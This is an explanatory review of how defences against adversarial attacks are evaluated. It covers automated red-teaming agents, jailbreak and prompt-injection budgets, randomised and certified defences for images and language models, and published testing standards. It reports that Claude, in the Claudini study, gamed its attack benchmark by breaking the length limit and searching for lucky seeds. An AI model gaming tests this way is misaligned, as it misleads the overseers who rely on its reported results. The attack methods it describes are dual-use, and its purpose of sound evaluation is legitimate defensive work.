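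*AgenticRed* (2026) reports the same kind of limit in AI agents that design whole attack systems. The agents kept returning to similar designs, probably because they had learned from the same research papers. Ten such agents may therefore add less variety than one person with a different background.

Agents may also cheat on the test. In one run described in *Claudini*, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then exceeded the length limit on attacks, searched for lucky random seeds and started each search from the previous best answer. Its score on the training example improved a lot, but its attacks didn't work better on new examples. Testers need to keep some goals hidden from the agent and check that the final attack obeys the threat model.

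*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. It was trained against defending models that were learning at the same time. The training took roughly as much computing as the final training stage of OpenAI's main models, far more than most outside testers could afford.

One experiment compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human participants. It did better when it could query the target and revise its attack, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stopped improving on the hard ones, while GPT-Red continued to make progress.

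This comparison used average success rates, so it doesn't show that GPT-Red would beat the combined best efforts of several hundred people, which the 2025 retest measured. GPT-Red also had access to the target's full run, its word probabilities and feedback from judge models. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is weaker evidence of robustness because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On strong attacks and scenarios kept out of that training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. A tester that helped build a defence is likely to miss the same weaknesses as the defence, so an independent attacker's failure would be stronger evidence.

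### When is a budget large enough?

Carlini argued in 2018 that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. This still seems right for an attacker with a private copy of the system. Extra steps take only computing time, so the tester should continue until several different searches have stopped improving.

He et al. count an attack's calls to the target, because every attack on a live system needs them and operators can restrict them. They object to using total computation because outsiders can't measure it for closed models, and because it counts computing on the attacker's own machine the same way as queries that could get an account banned.

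The budget can change which attack looks strongest. On one Llama model, an attack that refines its prompts with a second language model had a 60.5% success rate after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random alterations. After 100 calls, random alterations had the higher rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. A tester who chose the attack from the five-call results and then ran it for 100 calls would have missed the higher rate.

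However, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out, attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can take different amounts of effort. The attack that needed the fewest calls in the tests by He and colleagues, 3.9 on average, made heavy use of a second model to rewrite prompts before sending them. He and colleagues count the calls to that second model separately, so readers can see both counts.

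No single search budget would suit every test, because the number of attempts needed depends on both the target and the attack. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reached a 100% attack success rate on one small model within ten attempts per goal and gained almost nothing by doubling the limit, but needed more attempts on stronger models. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which compares attacks spread over several messages, found that success rates depended heavily on the budget for some attacks and barely changed for others. A budget copied from a paper about another model or attack may be much too small.

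Some researchers would rather measure the attacker's effort than set a limit on it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) discounts successes that take more steps, because the ordinary attack success rate counts a success on the first query the same as one on the last. This helps when comparing attacks, but it can make a defence that always fails eventually look as good as one that often holds.

*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the attack success rate to get the effort per success, then compares this with the same figure for the undefended model. If some goals never succeed, the result depends on the tester's step limit. Suppose a defence fails on 20% of goals after exactly 10 steps and holds on the rest however long the attacker tries. With a limit of 100 steps, the average effort is 82 steps per goal, or 410 per success. With a limit of 500, it is 402 steps per goal,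 or 2,010 per success. The defence looks almost five times as strong only because the tester ran more steps on the goals that never succeed.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model in dollars. Its attacker works through a fixed list of jailbreaks until one succeeds on a set share of requests in a field, paying the model's normal price for each query. An operator can easily compare the resulting figure with what an attacker might gain. But the estimate leaves out the attacker's labour, and a jailbreak that isn't on the list might be cheaper.

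Chen and colleagues didn't have the budget to run every version of their search for 500 steps, so they compared the versions at 100 steps and ran only the strongest for longer. A tester whose budget runs out while the attack success rate (ASR) is still rising can report the ASR at the last step, but can't use it to estimate how well the defence would hold against an attacker who continued.

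## Why are randomised and multi-step defences hard to test?

Most searches for an attack make small changes to the input and keep the ones that help. Randomness interferes with this because the same input gets a different result each time, so the attacker can't tell whether a change helped or the result improved by chance. Long chains of processing also interfere, because calculating which change would help takes a great deal of computation.

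To attack an image classifier, an attacker usually follows the gradient, which shows how to slightly change each pixel to mislead the classifier. Most of the defences in the 2018 retest had *obfuscated* gradients, which don't lead the search to a working attack even though one exists. Gradients can be obfuscated because a processing step, such as rounding, has no usable gradient, because random noise obscures the gradient, or because the gradient becomes extremely small or large over many steps.

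### Averaging over the randomness

The standard remedy for random noise is *expectation over transformation*. At each attack step, the attacker runs the same input through the defence k times with fresh random numbers, calculates the gradient each time, and follows the average:

direction = (1/k) × [ ∇L(x, ξ₁) + … + ∇L(x, ξₖ) ].

Here x is the current input, ξᵢ is the set of random numbers in run i, and ∇L is the gradient of L, a measure of how close the classifier is to a mistake.

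Suppose brightening one pixel would help the attack. The pixel's gradient is +1 on average, but the defence's randomness adds normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 67%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. The attack can still make progress with some signs wrong, because an image has thousands of pixels and a direction slightly better than chance is enough.

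Averaging multiplies the computation needed for the search. With 200 attack steps and 20 runs per step, the tester must calculate 4,000 gradients through the whole defence for each image.

### Defences that optimise at test time

Long chains are common in defences that run a new optimisation for each input, either to clean the image or to adjust the classifier. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of these defences on small colour photographs. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each of four defences still labelled correctly. The last column gives the same figure for the classifier without the defence.

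| Defence | Running time | Original test | Retest | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Adjusts the image using a second network | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Adjusts the image using a hand-written objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adds a layer that solves an equation in steps | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

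All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported. Four weakened an already robust classifier, and the worst reduced its accuracy under attack from 49.3% to 43.8% while taking 40 times as long to run.

A common shortcut for attacking such defences is to calculate the gradient as if the defence returned its input unchanged. Croce and colleagues warn that this works less well when the defence has many steps. Against the defence in the third row, they used a gradient-free attack that uses only the final label, and it removed the whole reported benefit.

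The fourth defence scored well partly because of how AutoAttack handles failed attacks. The defence's designers attacked the classifier without the extra layer, then fed the resulting images to the defended version. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and the undefended classifier was fairly robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test on 1,000 images, the defence scored 60.9%. The score fell to 52.2% when they altered every image as harmfully as they could, whether or not it fooled the undefended classifier.

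### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, a 2022 defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, is hard to test because it is both randomised and multi-step. In its usual setting for small photographs, it removes the noise in 100 steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one. The DiffPure paper reported that about 71% of images were still labelled correctly under attack.

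Calculating an exact gradient through the steps of a diffusion-based purifier normally requires storing each step's intermediate results. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran out of memory after 20 steps on a 40-gigabyte GPU. DiffPure's designers had avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient numerically and can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead calculated gradients through a shortened purifier that removed the same amount of noise in 20 larger steps. They then tested the adversarial images made with these gradients on the full defence.

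| Attack on DiffPure | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Treats the purifier as if it returned its input | 81.5% |
| Follows averaged gradients from the adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, with gradients from the shortened purifier | 63.6% |
| Follows averaged gradients from the shortened purifier | 46.8% |

Every row used the same defence and the same limit on altering the image, so the 35-point range comes entirely from the attacks. However, the shortened purifier can't be too crude. The last figure rose to 50.1% with 10 steps instead of 20, and to 62.9% with four.

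A weak attack can also hide a harmful design choice. GDMP, a similar defence, uses guidance to keep the purified image close to its input. Against the attack that ignores the purifier, GDMP scored about 75% with or without guidance. Against the stronger attack, it scored 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with the usual kind and 6.9% with another kind, probably because keeping the image close to the input also preserves the attacker's changes.

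In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) calculated the gradient through DiffPure's full chain by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. With 200 attack steps and 20 averaged runs per step, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.8%. Doubling the runs gave 45.6%, and doubling the attack steps gave 46.2%. Both changes are within the margin of error, so this particular search had levelled off.

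Defences score much higher when the attack uses fewer steps and averages fewer runs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffPure scored 69.0% against an attack with 20 steps and no averaging. Averaging ten runs at each step reduced the score to 56.0%, and an attack with 200 steps and 20 runs reduced it to 48.9%. Going from one run to ten lowered the scores of three other purifiers by 12 to 13 percentage points.

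A thorough test takes a lot of computing. Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one data-centre GPU to test a purifier with 30 denoising steps. Liu and colleagues needed about a week on eight GPUs to test 1,024 larger photographs.

### Does more purification help?

An operator can change how much noise the purifier adds, how many steps it takes to remove that noise, and how many times it repeats the process. Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps for two versions of DiffPure, one that adds fresh noise at each step and one that doesn't.

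| Denoising steps | Fresh noise: harmless images | Fresh noise: attacked images | No fresh noise: harmless images | No fresh noise: attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 45.8% | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 41.0% | 92.2% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 1 | 17.6% | not tested | 91.8% | 41.4% |

Without fresh noise, one denoising step was as robust as 100, so an operator could run the defence much faster with one step, and a tester could easily calculate its gradient. With fresh noise, accuracy under attack was about five percentage points higher with 100 steps. Some of that gain may be real protection, but the extra randomness also makes it harder to find successful attacks.

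When Lee and Kim added more noise at the start, accuracy on harmless images fell steadily. Accuracy under attack rose until they used about 200 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, then fell, probably because the purifier was destroying the image along with the attack.

On larger photographs, running the whole process a second time raised the lowest accuracy under attack from 19.8% to 25.0%, but reduced accuracy on harmless images from 64.8% to 59.1%. The strongest attack didn't always copy the defence exactly. On small photographs, when the defence used five rounds, the attack was strongest when it calculated gradients through only three.

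When Lee and Kim tested their own eight-round purifier, they tried six shortened versions of it in the attack. Accuracy under attack ranged from 55.8% to 62.7% depending on the version, and they reported the lowest figure. A tester who tried only the version that produced the weakest attack would have overstated the defence's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points.

### Should the attacker know the random numbers?

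In more recent work on diffusion purification, Liu and colleagues tested the role of randomness by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. The purifiers lost most of their robustness. Liu and colleagues concluded that the purifiers resist attacks mainly by being unpredictable and can be poor at removing adversarial perturbations.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested a purifier much like DiffPure. It labelled 71.9% of images correctly against an attack without averaging, 59.3% against one with averaging, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers. They call the last figure the "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest of the measured accuracy to misleading gradients.

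They also compared the directions of different attacks to see why averaging falls short, using a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The attacks that worked best for two different sets of random numbers had a similarity of 0.08. The averaged attack had a similarity of 0.17 to the best attack for the random numbers actually used. Averaging finds changes that help a little across many runs, but each submitted image goes through only one run.

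Liu and Wei are right that the purifier itself removes less of the attack than the earlier tests suggested. But their 23.7% understates the protection of a service that draws new random numbers after it receives each image. Let h(x′, ξ) be 1 if the classifier labels the altered image x′ correctly with random numbers ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

average over ξ of [ min over x′ of h(x′, ξ) ] ≤ min over x′ of [ average over ξ of h(x′, ξ) ].

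On the left, the attacker sees the random numbers and picks the best image for them. On the right, the attacker must choose one image before seeing them. Each ξ may have an image that works, even if no single image works for most of them. In that case, an attacker who doesn't know ξ fails because the defence is harder to beat, and a better search wouldn't help.

The known-numbers test therefore gives a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for such a service, and the averaged test gives an optimistic one. For the purifier tested by Liu and Wei, the true accuracy is probably between 23.7% and 59.3%, provided the known-numbers search missed few attacks. The upper figure is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a purifier of the same type to 41.0% with 200 attack steps and 20 averaged runs.

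The lower figure matters if an operator reuses random numbers or generates them predictably. But fresh random numbers help an attacker who can resubmit the same image.

Fixing the random numbers also helped Liu and Wei examine how purification works. They found that it moved an attacked image further from the original, from a distance of about 1.1 to 3.6, although the usual explanation is that it moves the image closer. This may be why attacks that assume the purifier returns its input unchanged do so badly. With fixed random numbers, the purifier shrank the spread of similar images to about a quarter of its original size. That makes it harder for an attacker to push an image into the wrong category, and the purifiers that shrank the spread more were also more robust.

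### Random defences for language models

Language models have the same problem. The search by Chen and colleagues added 20 *tokens* (the words or word fragments that a model reads) to each harmful request. It worked poorly only against the three defences that alter the text at random. The table gives the percentage of attacked requests that each defended model refused.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
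|---|---|---|---|
| Four without randomness | 0% | 0% to 2% | 0% |
| Replaces random tokens, then repairs the text | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Hides random tokens, then repairs the text | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM (changes random characters) | 62% | 68% | 64% |

Chen and colleagues call the robustness figures for the random defences loose upper bounds. Their search didn't converge reliably against these defences, even in 1,000 steps. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, since hiding tokens may score higher than SmoothLLM only because it is more random and therefore harder to search.

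Their other argument is weaker. They point out that 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request harmless, for instance by telling the model not to answer, and that their detector then passes it. The attacker changes the detector's verdict but still gets no harmful answer, so this example doesn't show that the true robustness is far below 80%, although it could be.

### What a certificate guarantees

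A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is robust, so Chen and colleagues also calculated certificates, which give a lower bound on robustness. The certificates apply to a detector that checks many randomly altered copies of a request and flags the request if the share that looks harmful reaches a threshold τ.

The calculation is simplest when the defence hides each token independently with probability β. Suppose the detector flags a share p of the copies of the original request, and the attacker replaces d of its tokens. In a share βᵈ of the copies, the defence hides all d replacements, so the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case, it misses every other copy. The share it still flags is therefore at least

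p − (1 − βᵈ).

The certificate holds as long as this is at least τ. The *certified radius* is the largest d for which it holds, so the detector is guaranteed to withstand up to that many replaced tokens.

Suppose p is 99.9% and β is 10%.

| Tokens replaced | Copies with every replacement hidden | Copies flagged, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0% |

The certified radius is two tokens at a threshold of 0.5% and one token at 5%, and there is no guarantee at 10%.

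Certificates for images can use much higher thresholds. If the defence adds bell-shaped noise of size σ to each pixel and the attacker changes the image by a total distance d, the corresponding bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With p at 99% and d equal to σ, at least 90.8% of the noisy copies still give the right answer, so the majority vote is still correct. In the text example with the same p, replacing a single token reduces the guaranteed share to 9%.

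Chen and colleagues reported an average radius of 2.02 tokens for a detector built from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The defence replaced 10% of tokens at random instead of hiding them, which gives nearly the same bound for the same p. The attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the request.

A detector built from Llama-3-8B had a reported average certified radius of 6.41 tokens with 25% of tokens replaced. That guarantee covers a narrower attack, in which the first ten tokens of the request stay fixed and the attacker can only replace tokens in the rest of the request or in the padding that the defence adds at the end. Neither certificate covers attacks that insert or delete tokens.

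A radius of two tokens gives no information about the 20-token attacks in the previous table. The refusal rates in that table also measure something different from the radius, so the two aren't upper and lower limits on the same quantity.

A very large radius isn't always desirable either. Chen and colleagues estimated that replacing about three key tokens was usually enough to remove a request's harmful meaning. A detector with a larger radius may keep flagging the request after it has become harmless. In the padded test, the radius became infinite when the defence hid every token after the first ten, because none of the attacker's changes reached the detector.

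### The threshold behind the radius

Both reported radii depend on a very low threshold of 0.0046%, which means the detector flags a request if about one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius for three of their detectors at other thresholds and with fewer copies.

| Threshold | Copies per request | Radius, hiding tokens | Radius, replacing tokens |
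|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1,000,000 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0046% | 100,000 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0046% | 10,000 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The number of copies matters because the tester can only estimate p. Chen and colleagues used the lowest value of p consistent with the sample at 99% confidence. If the detector flags all 10,000 copies, that value is 99.954%, which gives a radius of three tokens when the defence hides 10% of the tokens. If it flags all 100,000, the value is 99.9954% and the radius is four. A million copies give a better estimate of p, but the radius stays at four. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs.

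An operator would also need many copies. With 22,000 copies, a request right at the threshold would produce one flag on average, so a reliable verdict would take tens of thousands of checks per request. In the worked example, the detector is guaranteed to flag at least 0.9% of copies after two replacements, so a service that checked only one random copy could miss the attack up to 99.1% of the time.

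The low threshold could also cause many false alarms. If random changes make a harmless request look harmful once in 10,000 copies, its score is 0.01%, about twice the threshold, and the detector flags it. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues told the detector to treat unclear requests as safe. They then set the threshold by testing 100,000 altered copies of each of a set of ordinary questions. When none of a question's copies looked harmful, they could be 99% confident that its true rate was no higher than 0.0046%, and they used that figure as the threshold.

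They acknowledge that this doesn't establish the false-positive rate (FPR) on other harmless requests, because they used the same questions to set the threshold and didn't test it on new ones. An operator who found the FPR too high could raise the threshold, but at 1% the average radius is already less than one token.

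## What do published standards and guidelines ask for?

Researchers, governments and independent evaluators have published guidance on testing defences. Most of it is voluntary, and it gives more detail on what testers should report than on which settings they should use. The most specific guide to settings is still one from 2019, written for image classifiers.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for researchers who propose defences and for their reviewers. It has no official standing. They included an item only if they knew of several broken evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw. They also warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of 2019 didn't satisfy them all.

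The most serious flaws can invalidate a whole evaluation. To avoid them, a defence's designers should:

- state what the attacker wants, knows and can do;
- attack the complete defence with attacks adapted to it;
- report how well the system handles harmless inputs;
- check that stronger attacks succeed more often than weaker ones;
- describe every attack and its settings, especially the number of steps;
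- release the code and the trained model.

Releasing a defence's code saves retesters a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 image defences as attacking them.

If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, its designers should plot a ROC curve so that readers can see how each threshold would affect harmless users. The checklist sets no maximum false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues argue that the acceptable loss of ordinary accuracy depends on the use, and that any loss may be too much where attacks are rare and do little damage.

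The checklist doesn't ask testers to repeat the search at each threshold. They should repeat it at least for the thresholds an operator might use, because otherwise the attack is static at every threshold they didn't tune it for.

Two items apply to repeated checks, although no item mentions them by name. If a defence has a setting that supposedly makes attacks harder, its designers should weaken the setting and show that attacks then succeed. For a detector that checks each prompt 25 times, that would mean also attacking a version that checks once. If the defence uses randomness, the tester should first fix the random numbers and confirm that the attack works, because an attack that fails at this stage probably has a bug. The tester should then restore the randomness gradually and see whether the success rate falls.

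The checklist gives no fixed number of attack steps either, because the number needed varies so much. On two standard sets of photographs, attacks with full access generally levelled off within 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks without gradients often needed more than 100,000 queries, and some attacks with full access needed a million steps. The checklist is for tests with full access, so it has no item on how many inputs an attacker may submit to a live system.

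Running several versions of the same attack adds little to a test. Carlini and colleagues recommend including an attack that doesn't use gradients, one that uses only the model's final label, and one that the tester builds on a similar model and then tries on the defended one. Designers also shouldn't rely on an attack they used to train the defence when they test it. Attacks without gradients did badly against randomised defences in 2019, so their failure was weak evidence that such a defence worked.

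When designers compare a new defence with an old one, they should use the lowest robustness measured for the old one. If the old defence's designers reported 99% and a retest found 80%, the correct figure is 80%. In the 2018 advice that the checklist replaced, Carlini complained that the most common comparison in the literature was unfair. It compared a new defence's results against static attacks, say 90%, with an older defence's results against adaptive attacks, say 10%, which doesn't show which defence is stronger.

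### NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems and the measures against them. Its guidance is voluntary. It does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use, so it sets no general limit on ASR or FPR.

Vassilev's team wants people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, including with attacks it wasn't designed to stop. They also want standard benchmarks, because papers use such different assumptions and methods that their results routinely can't be compared. They recommend comparing defences by measuring security, accuracy and other qualities, then placing each defence on a *Pareto plot*, which has an axis for each quality.

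On such a plot, one defence is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every axis and better on at least one. Suppose detector A catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 2%, B catches 90% at 5%, and C catches 75% at 3%. A beats C on both rates, but neither A nor B is clearly better than the other.

These invented points also depend on each detector's threshold. If C could catch 95% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, it would be the best choice for an operator who can tolerate that many false alarms. The plot should therefore show a whole curve instead of a single point for each detector with an adjustable threshold.

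A test can also miss the system people use. Vassilev and colleagues note that compressed models, which take less computing to run, inherit the weaknesses of the full version and add new ones. They also warn that a defence designed for attacks on one kind of input, such as text or images, is unlikely to withstand attacks that combine several kinds.

The guidelines say that testing is unlikely to be enough on its own. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour, so training that only makes it rarer leaves the model open to attack. They still describe testing as useful because it can rule out many attacks and make the rest too difficult for many attackers. For high-stakes uses, they suggest that organisations also consider other precautions.

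In January 2025, NIST also published for comment the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its guidance for developers whose models people could misuse.

### The UK's five steps

The UK government's advice appears in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025. It is recommended practice for developers of the most capable models, and comes with a template of questions for them to answer. The process has five steps:

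1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally with the attackers they should stop and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some prevent users from getting harmful output, some keep attackers off the system altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as attacks by experts, automated attacks and tests on existing sets of prompts. Outsiders should either gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
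4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the explanation with outsiders.

The institute gives the example of a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model" for cyberattacks. No test can confirm that this requirement is met, because a single success after any number of attempts would violate it. A developer could make it testable by adding limits, for example that an attacker with one account and 200 attempts gets usable help with no more than 1% of a set of requests. Under the five steps, the developer chooses those numbers.

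Under the third step, developers can use static tests as one kind of evidence, but relying on them alone would repeat the mistake found in the retests.

In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* added an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The example uses the results of test attacks to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to evade the safeguards, then puts that estimate into a model of the overall risk. The attack success rate (ASR) alone isn't enough to estimate that risk, because it also depends on how many real attackers would keep trying for that long.

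The institute has reported effort as working time. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a *universal jailbreak* (one method that works on many forbidden requests) rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Hours are easier for most readers to interpret than attack steps, but they depend on the testers' skill and tools. Safeguards that a company's own staff took ten hours to break aren't necessarily stronger than safeguards the institute's experts broke in five.

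The UK also has a voluntary code on AI cyber security. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists a duty for developers and operators to design systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. A tester checking a filter against that goal would still have to choose the attacks, the threshold and the budget.

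### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. It is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it gives developers a way to comply with binding rules in the EU's AI Act. Developers may also show compliance by other means. The rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement can include demands for information and model recalls.

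The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. It doesn't cover AI systems as such, so a company that sells only a prompt filter has no duties under it.

Developers who sign must generally use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Researchers have for years treated adaptive attacks as the proper test, so a developer who used only static attacks would struggle to argue that its testing was state of the art.

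The code also covers how hard testers should work to find out what a model can do. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers should match the abilities of likely misusers, for example by adjusting rate limits, tools and the computing used for each answer. The rule applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, but the same reasoning could also be used to set the budget for attacks on a safeguard.

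This differs from the 2019 checklist, in which Carlini and colleagues assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as much time as necessary. Matching the test to likely attackers gives it a finite budget and produces a result that an operator can use more directly. But someone has to decide who the likely attackers are. A developer who expects amateurs with 20 attempts each could report a much lower ASR for the same safeguard than one who expects a criminal group with 20,000.

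Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is already proven to be comparably safe or the signatories can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators may need, including gradients, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safeguards, which provide a baseline for judging what the safeguards add.

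Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could follow the code and accept quite different ASRs. The European Commission describes a taskforce of signatories, chaired by its AI Office, that is meant to make them apply the code consistently. The taskforce might eventually narrow such differences. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published sample wording that developers can adapt for their own safety frameworks under the code.

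### Proposals from evaluators and researchers

GovAI, a research organisation, makes one of the most direct requests for false positive rates (FPRs) in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including FPRs on harmless prompts. It also recommends reporting how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.

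A shared set of harmless prompts would make false positive rates much easier to compare. A shared set of attacks would need an adaptive test alongside it, because developers could train on the set.

GovAI also recommends reporting results separately for each major version of a product, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. It suggests special access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the safeguards for them. This could reduce the harm from false alarms without loosening the filter for everyone, but the developer would have a second operating point to test.

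SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It tests models in a form as close as possible to what users will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, which would provide the baseline that the EU code's access rules allow for.

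### The 2026 protocol for action-level defences

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing *action-level* defences, which restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. They were concerned that most of the evidence for these defences came from static benchmarks, as it once had for filters. The protocol is a non-binding proposal from one security company.

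The attacker knows the defence and its rules, and controls at least one source that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can't change the model or the software that enforces the rules. The first run, on Progent, covered only part of the protocol.

| | Full protocol | First run |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Progent, CaMeL and other available defences | Progent |
| Test cases | All 629 attack cases in AgentDojo, plus a second benchmark | 160 AgentDojo cases, run three times |
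| Attacks | Text optimised against the defence, false signs of where data came from, tricking users into giving approval, and leaks through side channels | The standard attack and one handwritten adaptive attack |
| Measurements | Attack success, utility, requests for user approval, and extra computing | Attack success, utility and number of model calls |

Requests for approval are the protocol's closest equivalent to false alarms. A defence could achieve a low ASR by asking the user to approve every action, but users would soon tire of the requests and might approve a malicious one.

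The low ASRs in the first run agree with Progent's published results, which were 1.0% for static attacks on AgentDojo and roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for its designers' own adaptive attacks. With Progent, the agent's utility under the standard attack stayed at 31.9% on banking tasks. On office tasks it fell by about half, from 56.3% to 28.5%, with no measurable gain in security, because no attack on those tasks had succeeded even without Progent. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

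Narisetty and colleagues would count a near-zero attack success rate under a strong, optimised attack as evidence that action-level defences are better than filters. They don't define "near-zero" or set a number of attack steps or attempts. Their three runs used identical attacks with the randomness in the agent's answers turned off, so they measured how repeatable the results were, not what an attacker could achieve by changing the attack and trying again.

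The next attack they want to try uses only actions the agent already has permission to take, so it would not violate Progent's rules. The protocol also leaves out harm done through text alone, such as when a planted instruction makes the agent write a misleading summary.

### What developers disclose

Developers report their own tests in system cards, and the details they give vary a lot. Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates for repeated attempts and for models with and without probes. To judge the probes, an operator would also need to know their false positive rate at the threshold used in the test.

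OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeed less than 4% of the time. This is a rate per attempt, so an operator can't tell from it what share of goals an attacker would reach within a given budget.

Some tests of what models can do already allow repeated attempts. The Future of Life Institute found "pass@5" results in reporting on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These results give the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in five tries. Developers could report safeguard tests in the same way, as the attack success rate (ASR) within k attempts.

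*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three detailed model reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. An auditor could check safeguard tests in the same way, using a list that includes the threshold, false positive rate (FPR), number of detection iterations and attack budget.

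### Settings left to the tester

The table shows which guidance applies to each part of a test, and what the tester or developer still has to decide.

| Part of the test | Relevant guidance | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 2019 checklist, UK principles and 2026 protocol: describe the attacker. EU code: match likely misusers | Which attackers to include |
| Adaptive attacks | 2019 checklist, NIST taxonomy and 2026 protocol: try to break the particular defence | Which attacks to try |
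| Harmless inputs | 2019 checklist: report accuracy. GovAI: report FPR. 2026 protocol: report utility and approval requests | Which inputs to use, and the highest acceptable FPR |
| Threshold | 2019 checklist: plot a ROC curve | Which threshold the main result uses |
| Detection iterations | 2019 checklist, indirectly: weaken protective settings and fix the randomness | Number of passes and combination rule |
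| Attack steps | 2019 checklist: continue until doubling the steps no longer helps | When to stop if the budget runs out first |
| Attempts | EU code, indirectly: adapt rate limits to likely misusers | Number of attempts and accounts |
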